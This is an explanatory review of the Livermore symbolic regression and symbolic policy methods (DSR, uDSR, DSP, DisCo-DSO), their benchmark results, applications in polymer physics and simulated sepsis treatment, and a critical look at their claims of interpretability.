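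The rearrangement limits how the token can be used. A formula with the token can't contain a second one or any ordinary adjustable constants, and the token can't sit inside a sine, because many different inputs have the same sine. If noise pushes y below sin(x₁), the logarithm is undefined, and where the difference is close to zero, a small error in y becomes a large one in the fit.

### Results on SRBench

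William La Cava and colleagues, none of them from the Livermore team, published SRBench in 2021 with results for 14 methods, including DSR. Landajuela and colleagues ran uDSR on all 252 datasets and compared it with those results. They added NeSymReS, which relies on pre-training, and SINDy, which fits weighted sums of chosen terms.

For the 130 problems with a known formula, SRBench measures exact recovery and accuracy. A formula counts as accurate if its R² on held-out data exceeds 0.999, which means its typical error is less than about 3% of the spread in the values. The ranks below are averaged over four noise levels and shown for a selection of the 17 methods.

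| Method | Rank for exact recovery | Rank for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 1 | 1 |
| AI Feynman | 2 | 6 |
| DSR | 4 | 14 |
| GP-GOMEA | 7 | 3 |
| Operon | 11 | 2 |
| MRGP | 17 | 5 |

uDSR's lead was large for exact recovery and smaller for accuracy. DSR did well at finding true formulas but poorly at finding close approximations when it missed them, which fits its failure on Nguyen problem 12. MRGP, another genetic programming method, had the opposite profile.

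The other 122 datasets have no known formula, so SRBench evaluates methods on accuracy and formula size, measured by the number of nodes in the expression tree. Landajuela's team describes uDSR as highest in all three categories, but in this one it was among four methods that no other method beat on both measures. Operon was more accurate but produced larger formulas, while DSR and SINDy produced smaller but less accurate ones.

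Two features of the test favoured uDSR. uDSR could try 2 million formulas for each sub-problem, so it could try more in total on a problem that it split into several pieces. It also includes AI Feynman's method of simplification, and most of the 130 known formulas come from a collection of physics equations that AI Feynman's creators assembled to test that system.

### Which parts help

The team then tested every combination of the five parts. Four can be on or off, and the fifth, pre-training, can use supervised learning or reinforcement learning, or be off, which gives 48 combinations. They ran each combination ten times on each of the 130 problems, for a total of 62,400 runs, each with up to 500,000 formulas per sub-problem.

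Performance generally improved as the team switched on more parts, and the full system with reinforcement-learning pre-training did best. Genetic programming and the linear token usually improved performance the most. AI Feynman's simplification helped less when more of the other parts were on, and it multiplies the computation required by roughly the number of sub-problems.

Pre-training had mixed effects. Genetic programming did worse with supervised pre-training than without pre-training. Pre-trained networks began with better formulas, but some assigned such high probability to their first guesses that they explored too little afterwards.

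The experiment underestimates the neural network's contribution, because "DSR off" only stopped the network from learning. The network still generated the starting formulas, with all of DSR's priors and constraints. Even so, the experiment and the hybrid's results together suggest that much of the improvement since 2021 came from older techniques, evolution and least squares, used within the DSO framework.

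That improvement makes the formulas harder to read. Landajuela and colleagues found that the linear token, and to a lesser extent genetic programming, adds a lot of length relative to the gain in accuracy. They advise users who want a short formula to consider leaving them out.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Outside researchers collected the results behind DSR's rankings, but uDSR's creators ran the evaluation in which it placed first. The 2022 SRBench competition provides some outside evidence for the Livermore software. More recent papers have mostly used DSR as a baseline. Bastiani and colleagues' system outperformed it on SRBench, and Sun and colleagues' system did so on formulas of 15 or 16 tokens. Those results come from developers of rival methods and don't show how uDSR would compare. uDSR's lead on SRBench dates from 2022 and needs a new independent test.

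The field has meanwhile turned to large language models. In a typical system, the model takes a description of the variables and proposes the form of an equation. A numerical program fits the constants, and the model uses the remaining errors to revise its proposal. This takes the idea behind the Wikipedia prior much further, because the model was trained on much of the scientific literature and can use what the variables mean, whereas DSR is given only their numerical values.

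That knowledge makes the older benchmarks less useful, because a language model that recovers a textbook law of physics may be recalling it rather than discovering it. Researchers built LLM-SRBench to make such recall less helpful.

*Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 61.3%, averaged over three language models, on LSR-Synth, one part of that benchmark. The next-best system reached about 42%. The paper's system, HarnessSR, gives a language model up to five roles, such as planning the search and diagnosing why an equation fails, then optimizes the instructions for each role and the order in which the roles work. These figures measure numerical accuracy within a tolerance of 0.01 on data like those used for fitting, so they can't be compared with uDSR's recovery rates.

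HarnessSR can use PySR, a genetic programming tool, to run the search. The language model chooses the variables and operators, sets constraints, and suggests starting formulas for PySR to evolve. DSO's recurrent network played a similar role in the 2021 hybrid, but with far less prior knowledge.

### A recent use in polymer physics

In *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026), Kunjir, Popova and colleagues used DSO and PyOperon, a Python version of Operon, to look for better approximations to three known functions. Physicists can already calculate all three numerically, so the aim was to find compact formulas that are easy to differentiate or integrate. The table gives the largest relative error of each approximation over the range tested.

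| Problem | Best earlier approximation | DSO | PyOperon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force needed to stretch a stiff chain, such as DNA | 0.9% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Factorial n!, learned directly | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ % | 7.5% | 0.012% |
| Factorial n!, learning only a correction | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ % | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ % | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ % |
| End-to-end length of a flexible chain, correction of fixed form | 6.0% | 1.16% | 1.14% |
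| End-to-end length of a flexible chain, correction of free form | 6.0% | 28% | 2.3% |

DSO improved on the earlier approximations in three of the five cases, but PyOperon had the smaller maximum error in all five. How the researchers posed the factorial problem mattered more than which program they used. When DSO had to find the whole function, it did no better than Stirling's 18th-century formula. The researchers then gave both programs the first levels of a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside other fractions) and had them find only the remainder. This cut DSO's largest error by a factor of about 500,000.

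DSO's answer to the smaller question is also the best sign in the study that it can find real structure. All six runs produced the same formula for the remainder,

22.101/(n + 1.2505/(n + 1.1432)),

which has the form of the next two levels of the exact continued fraction. The first constant is within 0.12% of the true value, though the second is about 24% too high. PyOperon's remainder fits better near n = 1, where both make their largest errors, but DSO's is more accurate from about n = 2.2 upwards. At n = 100, far outside the range used for fitting, DSO's error is about a tenth of PyOperon's.

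The formula for the stiff chain is less impressive as a discovery. It consists of the best earlier approximation, with the same constants, multiplied by

1.008·sin(0.622·exp[tanh((0.25/(1 − x)²)² + 1.374²)]),

where x is how far the chain has stretched as a fraction of its full length. Over the whole range, this factor only falls from about 1.007 to 1.001. It makes the approximation more accurate, but a physicist would struggle to find a meaning in it.

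Kunjir and colleagues warn that their study is not a controlled comparison of DSO and PyOperon, because the two programs had different search budgets. In the direct factorial test, DSO sampled 15,000 formulas, while PyOperon ran for 1,000 generations with a population of 1,000. The Livermore team allowed 2 million formulas per run in its own main tests.

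## Control policies as formulas, and the claim to interpretability

DSO's other built-in task is control, in which a formula decides what a machine does next. *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, deep symbolic policy (DSP), which replaces the usual neural networks with formulas. The team argues that short formulas "can facilitate human understanding, while also being transparent and exhibiting predictable behavior".

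### Scoring a formula in a simulator

In the cart-pole task, a controller keeps a hinged pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. At every step, the simulator reports the cart's position s₁ and velocity s₂, the pole's angle s₃, and the speed s₄ at which the pole is turning. A formula that turns these numbers into a push is a policy. For example,

a = 17.17s₃ + 1.2s₄

pushes the cart towards the side to which the pole is leaning or falling. A later rival to DSP found this formula.

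In DSP, the recurrent network generates candidate formulas as it does in DSR. The program then tests each formula in the simulator. It uses the formula to calculate a push from the current readings, applies the push, and repeats until the attempt, called an episode, ends. The formula's score is its average total reward per episode, and the risk-seeking policy gradient trains the network on the best scorers. The network only generates the formulas, whereas in ordinary deep reinforcement learning it chooses every push itself.

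### Several actions and the anchor model

Many machines have to perform several actions at once, and each action needs its own formula. With |L| tokens in the library and k tokens per formula, there are up to |L|^k sequences for one action and |L|^(nk) combinations for n actions. For example, a library of ten tokens allows up to 10³⁰ combinations for three actions with ten-token formulas.

DSP avoids this search by starting with an anchor model, a neural policy that already performs the task. Take Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three actions:

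1. DSP searches for a formula for the first action while the anchor supplies the second and third. It keeps the best formula.
2. DSP searches for the second formula. The first formula now supplies its own action, and the anchor supplies only the third.
3. DSP searches for the third formula, with the first two in place. The anchor no longer does anything.

This takes n searches of size |L|^k, or 3 × 10¹⁰ sequences in the example. A separate optimizer then adjusts the constants.

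DSP scores each candidate by how well the whole robot moves, not by how closely the formula matches the anchor. A later formula can therefore compensate for flaws in an earlier one. But DSP chooses the first formula to work alongside the anchor and does not revisit its form, so it can miss three formulas that would work well only together.

### Results on eight tasks

The DSP team reported that its formulas outperformed seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms in average rank and average normalized reward across eight tasks. *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a rival method, ESPL. Guo, Zhang and colleagues took DSP's scores from the original paper. For each neural algorithm, they kept the best of three runs, because the DSP team had kept the best of three runs per action. The table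 gives average rewards over 1,000 episodes, and higher is better.

| Task | Actions | DSP | ESPL | Best neural policy | Imitation formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 211.8 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 99.1 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Pendulum | 1 | −155.4 | −151.7 | −145.5 | −1,206.9 |
| Double pendulum | 1 | 9,149.9 | 9,359.9 | 9,359.9 | 637.2 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 1 | 891.9 | 890.4 | 892.9 | −19.2 |
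| Lunar lander | 2 | 261.4 | 283.6 | 276.9 | 56.1 |
| Hopper | 3 | 2,122.4 | 2,442.5 | 2,743.9 | 47.4 |
| Two-legged walker | 4 | 311.8 | 309.4 | 314.2 | −110.8 |

DSP came fifth of ten methods, with an average rank of 4.6, behind ESPL (3.5) and the neural algorithms TD3 (2.9), SAC (3.0) and TRPO (4.1). Without ESPL and the imitation formulas, it would have been fourth of eight. Ranks exaggerate some differences, since five of the neural algorithms scored within four points of one another, out of about 9,360, on the double pendulum. The scores support a more modest claim than the original one: a few short formulas can come close to a good neural policy on most of these tasks, though not on Hopper.

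The imitation formulas show why DSP tests candidates in the simulator. The DSP team recorded what a good neural policy did in each situation and used DSR to fit a formula to each action. The resulting formulas worked only on the mountain car. A formula can match the network's actions closely on average and still make a small error that tips the pole into a position the recording never covered, where the next error may be larger.

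ESPL trains one network whose units are mathematical operators, while a selector learns which connections to remove. The remaining connections form the policy. ESPL needs neither an anchor nor a second network to write formulas. DSP used 2 million episodes on each one-action task, compared with ESPL's 500. On the other three tasks, DSP used about 130 to 400 times as many episodes as ESPL.

ESPL's formulas average 12.9 in length, about 55% longer than DSP's 8.3, though Guo and colleagues call them "only slightly longer". Their counts also seem to leave out multiplying coefficients. They report a length of three for the cart-pole formula above, but their definition, which counts operators, constants and variables, gives seven.

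### Proofs of stability

An engineer who has a formula for the policy and equations for the machine can combine the two and analyse the result. The DSP team did this to prove stability for the three tasks whose equations of motion were known.

The cart-pole formula above shows how such an argument can work. Near the upright position, the pole's angle θ approximately obeys θ″ = Aθ − Ba. Here A and B are positive numbers that depend on the masses, the pole's length and the strength of the push. Substituting a = 17.17θ + 1.2θ′ gives

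θ″ + 1.2Bθ′ + (17.17B − A)θ = 0.

If 17.17B is larger than A, this is the equation of a damped spring, so small tilts die away. The usual simulator settings meet this condition by a wide margin. A weakness is also visible in the formula. It ignores s₁ and s₂, so nothing in it stops the cart from drifting sideways while the pole stays upright.

Such a proof holds for a real machine only as far as the equations describe it. Formulas also aren't the only policies open to formal analysis. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a stated property, to analyse a trained policy for treating sepsis. The tool builds only the states that the policy can reach, which keeps the calculation manageable. It needs a model of how patients move between states, just as the stability proofs need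 equations of motion.

### Formulas for treating sepsis

In sepsis, the immune response to an infection or injury damages the patient's own organs. In *Learning Sparse Symbolic Policies for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Pettit, Petersen and colleagues used DSP to look for treatments in a simulator. Every 12 simulated hours, a policy sets 11 hypothetical drugs. Each drug strengthens or weakens the effect of one cytokine, a small signalling molecule, on a scale from −1 to 1.

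The team first trained a neural policy. It then fixed a drug at −1 or 1 wherever this reduced performance by less than 5%, and used DSP to find formulas for the remaining drugs. Finally, it set drugs to zero wherever performance stayed within 5%. It tested each stage on 100 sets of patient characteristics not used in training, with three runs for each.

| Policy | Simulated mortality |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 55.7% |
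| Full neural network | 10.3% |
| Network with some drugs fixed | 37.0% |
| Formulas and fixed drugs | 33.0% |
| Final version, with six drugs unused | 29.0% |

The final policy nearly halves mortality compared with no treatment, but its mortality is almost three times the network's. Pettit and colleagues present this as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. But nearly all the increase in mortality in the table came from fixing drug doses before the search for formulas began, which suggests that the formulas weren't the problem. Perhaps the 5% losses accumulated, or the fixed doses suited the training patients better than the test patients. The later improvements of four points each could be due to chance, since there were only 300 runs per policy.

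Three of the 11 drugs have constant non-zero doses, and the other two follow these formulas:

TNF drug = sin(IL8) − sin(sIL1r)

IL8 drug = cos(IL8 − IL1)

The names on the right stand for measured cytokine levels. The team, which included the simulator's creator, interprets the second formula clinically. In their interpretation, IL8 recruits immune cells and IL1 spreads inflammation. When the two levels diverge, inflammation is spreading too fast, so the policy responds by "down-regulating IL8".

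The formula is short enough for anyone to check that reading. The team says that the difference between the levels stays between 0 and about 0.5 in this situation. Over that range, the cosine lowers the dose only from 1 to about 0.88, so the policy always boosts IL8 strongly and adjusts the dose only slightly in response to inflammation. The team also found that the first two terms of the cosine's Taylor series, 1 − (IL8 − IL1)²/2, worked equally well, so the cosine has no special biological meaning.

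### Decision trees with DisCo-DSO

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as "push left" and "push right". A decision tree suits them better than an equation. At each step, the tree compares a reading with a threshold and takes one of two branches, until it reaches an action.

To find such a tree, ordinary DSO would generate the questions with blank thresholds, and a separate optimizer would test many values for the blanks. Each test requires more episodes in the simulator. Pettit and colleagues designed DisCo-DSO so that the network generates each threshold along with its question. The network outputs the parameters of a bell-shaped distribution, and the program draws the threshold from it. Each sample is therefore a complete tree that needs only one round of scoring.

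The results of earlier tests in the tree limit later thresholds. If x₁ lies between 0 and 5 and an earlier test has shown that it is not below 2, the next threshold for x₁ must lie between 2 and 5. The user has to supply the starting ranges, and the team warns that poor estimates could hurt performance.

DisCo-DSO had the highest average reward on all four tasks in the team's comparison with earlier methods. A method using evolutionary search came second on three of the tasks.

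| Task | DisCo-DSO reward | Tree size | Evolutionary reward | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −76.6 | 18 | −97.1 | 5 |
| Cart-pole | 500.0 | 14 | 499.6 | 5 |
| Lunar lander | 99.2 | 23 | −87.6 | 17 |
| Mountain car | −101.0 | 15 | −104.9 | 13 |

The evolutionary trees are smaller on every task, although the team describes its own trees as having "comparable or lower complexity". On cart-pole, DisCo-DSO's tree is almost three times as large for a gain of 0.4 points. Two of the reported sizes also can't be right, because they are even. The team defines size as the number of questions and actions in the tree, and that total is always odd when each question has two branches.

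On equations, DisCo-DSO's average test score across the team's regression benchmarks was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for DSR.

### Short, readable and true

"Interpretable" can mean at least five things here. A formula may be short, readable by a person, open to formal analysis, predictable in new situations, or true to the process behind the data. Formulas often have some of these properties but not others. DSR's exp((x/(x + x))·log(x)) is exactly √x, so it counts as a full recovery, but most readers wouldn't recognise it until they simplified x/(x + x) to ½.

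The Livermore researchers measured length directly, as does most of the field. *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, for example, describes methods that keep expressions short to produce explainable models. But length is an imperfect guide to readability. *SRBench++* (De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) compares f(g(h(x))), counted as four nodes, with f(x) + h(x)·g(x), counted as eight. The longer expression can be easier to reason about because the reader can take its parts separately. DSO's correction for the stiff polymer chain is nested, with a tanh inside an exponential inside a sine. De Franca and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus on how to measure interpretability.

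The Livermore team's best reply is that its main comparison doesn't need a precise measure. The sepsis network had about 5,700 weights, while the final policy had two short formulas and a few constants, so the policy is simpler by any sensible measure. That reply is convincing when comparing formulas with networks, but it doesn't help to choose between formulas of 8 and 13 symbols, or show that a reader would understand either one correctly.

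None of these Livermore studies tested the formulas on human readers. The people who built the sepsis policy interpreted it clinically themselves, and they didn't ask independent doctors to explain the formulas or predict a dose. Guo and colleagues included a human study in their paper, but it tested their own method.

Their lunar lander policy is a good example of what a formula can offer a reader. The main engine follows

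a₁ = (0.14 − 2.57s₄)(0.48 − 0.68 log(0.5s₂)) − 1.44,

where s₂ is the height and s₄ the vertical speed, negative when falling. With a descent speed of 0.5, the result is −0.08 at a height of 1, which leaves the engine off, and 2.1 at a height of 0.1, which means nearly full power. The craft saves its braking for the last moment. One of the Hopper formulas, by contrast, is a fraction with a long exponential in both the numerator and the denominator. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability declines as tasks become more complex.

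Anyone can calculate what a formula will do with a given set of readings, but the same is true of a neural network. Predicting what will happen over many steps is harder because it also depends on the machine or patient. The two sepsis formulas are easy to calculate, yet nobody can tell from them alone which simulated patients will die.

Recovery tests check whether an equation matches the underlying process. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-Based Symbolic Regression* uses the example of data from a damped pendulum. Both e⁻ˣcos(6x) and a sum of five cosines give good predictions beyond the training data, but only the first separates into a decay and an oscillation, which is how a physicist would describe the motion. A control task, by contrast, usually has no single true formula to recover, because many policies can balance the same pole.

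### What the competition's expert judged

The 2022 SRBench competition came closest to an outside test of interpretability. In its real-world track, programs had to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. The organizers ran each program ten times per dataset and kept the model with the best test accuracy.

An infectious disease expert, Maimuna Majumder, then rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. Majumder read the formulas, at least those of reasonable length, but the screen also showed the name of the program, its accuracy and simplicity scores, and plots of its predictions. A high rating could therefore reflect a good plot as much as a clear formula, and a person can trust a model without understanding it.

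The final score combined accuracy, simplicity and trust in a harmonic mean, which penalizes a low result on any of them. According to SRBench (2022), uDSR won with 5.75, ahead of QLattice with 5.21. The published ranking does not give the trust ratings separately, so uDSR may have won without the highest trust rating. The scores must have been rescaled in some way that the organisers' report does not explain, because accuracy, measured by R², can't exceed 1, which would keep the harmonic mean of the three raw scores below 3.

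De Franca and colleagues describe uDSR's winning model as a plausible linear model with one interaction. Such a model is easy to read and close to what a statistician might have tried first. The ranking lists only eight programs, so uDSR beat seven rivals in this track, not the 12 in Livermore's announcement. Majumder was one of the organisers, and the Livermore entrants became co-authors of the report after the results were out.

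uDSR came third in the synthetic track, where the differences among the top five were not statistically significant. It found the exact formula in every run on the two easier recovery problems, and no program solved the two harder ones. On a test of extrapolation, one of its formulas matched part of the training range but went badly wrong outside it. A readable formula can still be a poor guide to new situations.

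For SRBench's 2023 competition, the organisers asked entrants in an interpretability track to write their own analysis of what their model meant. This tests whether a model supports a good explanation, but the entrants have an incentive to find one. The organisers acknowledge that an expert must first decide what counts as interpretable, and that other researchers can't easily reproduce that judgment.

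### The networks behind the formulas

DSP bypasses its neural networks without explaining them. The network that generates the formulas remains opaque, as in DSR, and so does the anchor network. In the sepsis study, a doctor can't learn from the formulas how the original network achieved 10.3% mortality, because the formulas prescribe a different and much less effective treatment.

Much of the formulas' clarity also comes from their inputs. Each of the eight control tasks has between 2 and 24 inputs, most with an obvious physical meaning, such as an angle or a speed. The sepsis policy receives cytokine levels and a measure of tissue damage. A camera image, by contrast, has thousands of pixels, and a formula written in pixel values would mean little. Guo and colleagues suggest first using a neural network to extract meaningful variables from the image. The formula might then be short and clear,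 but a reader would have to trust an opaque network to measure its variables.
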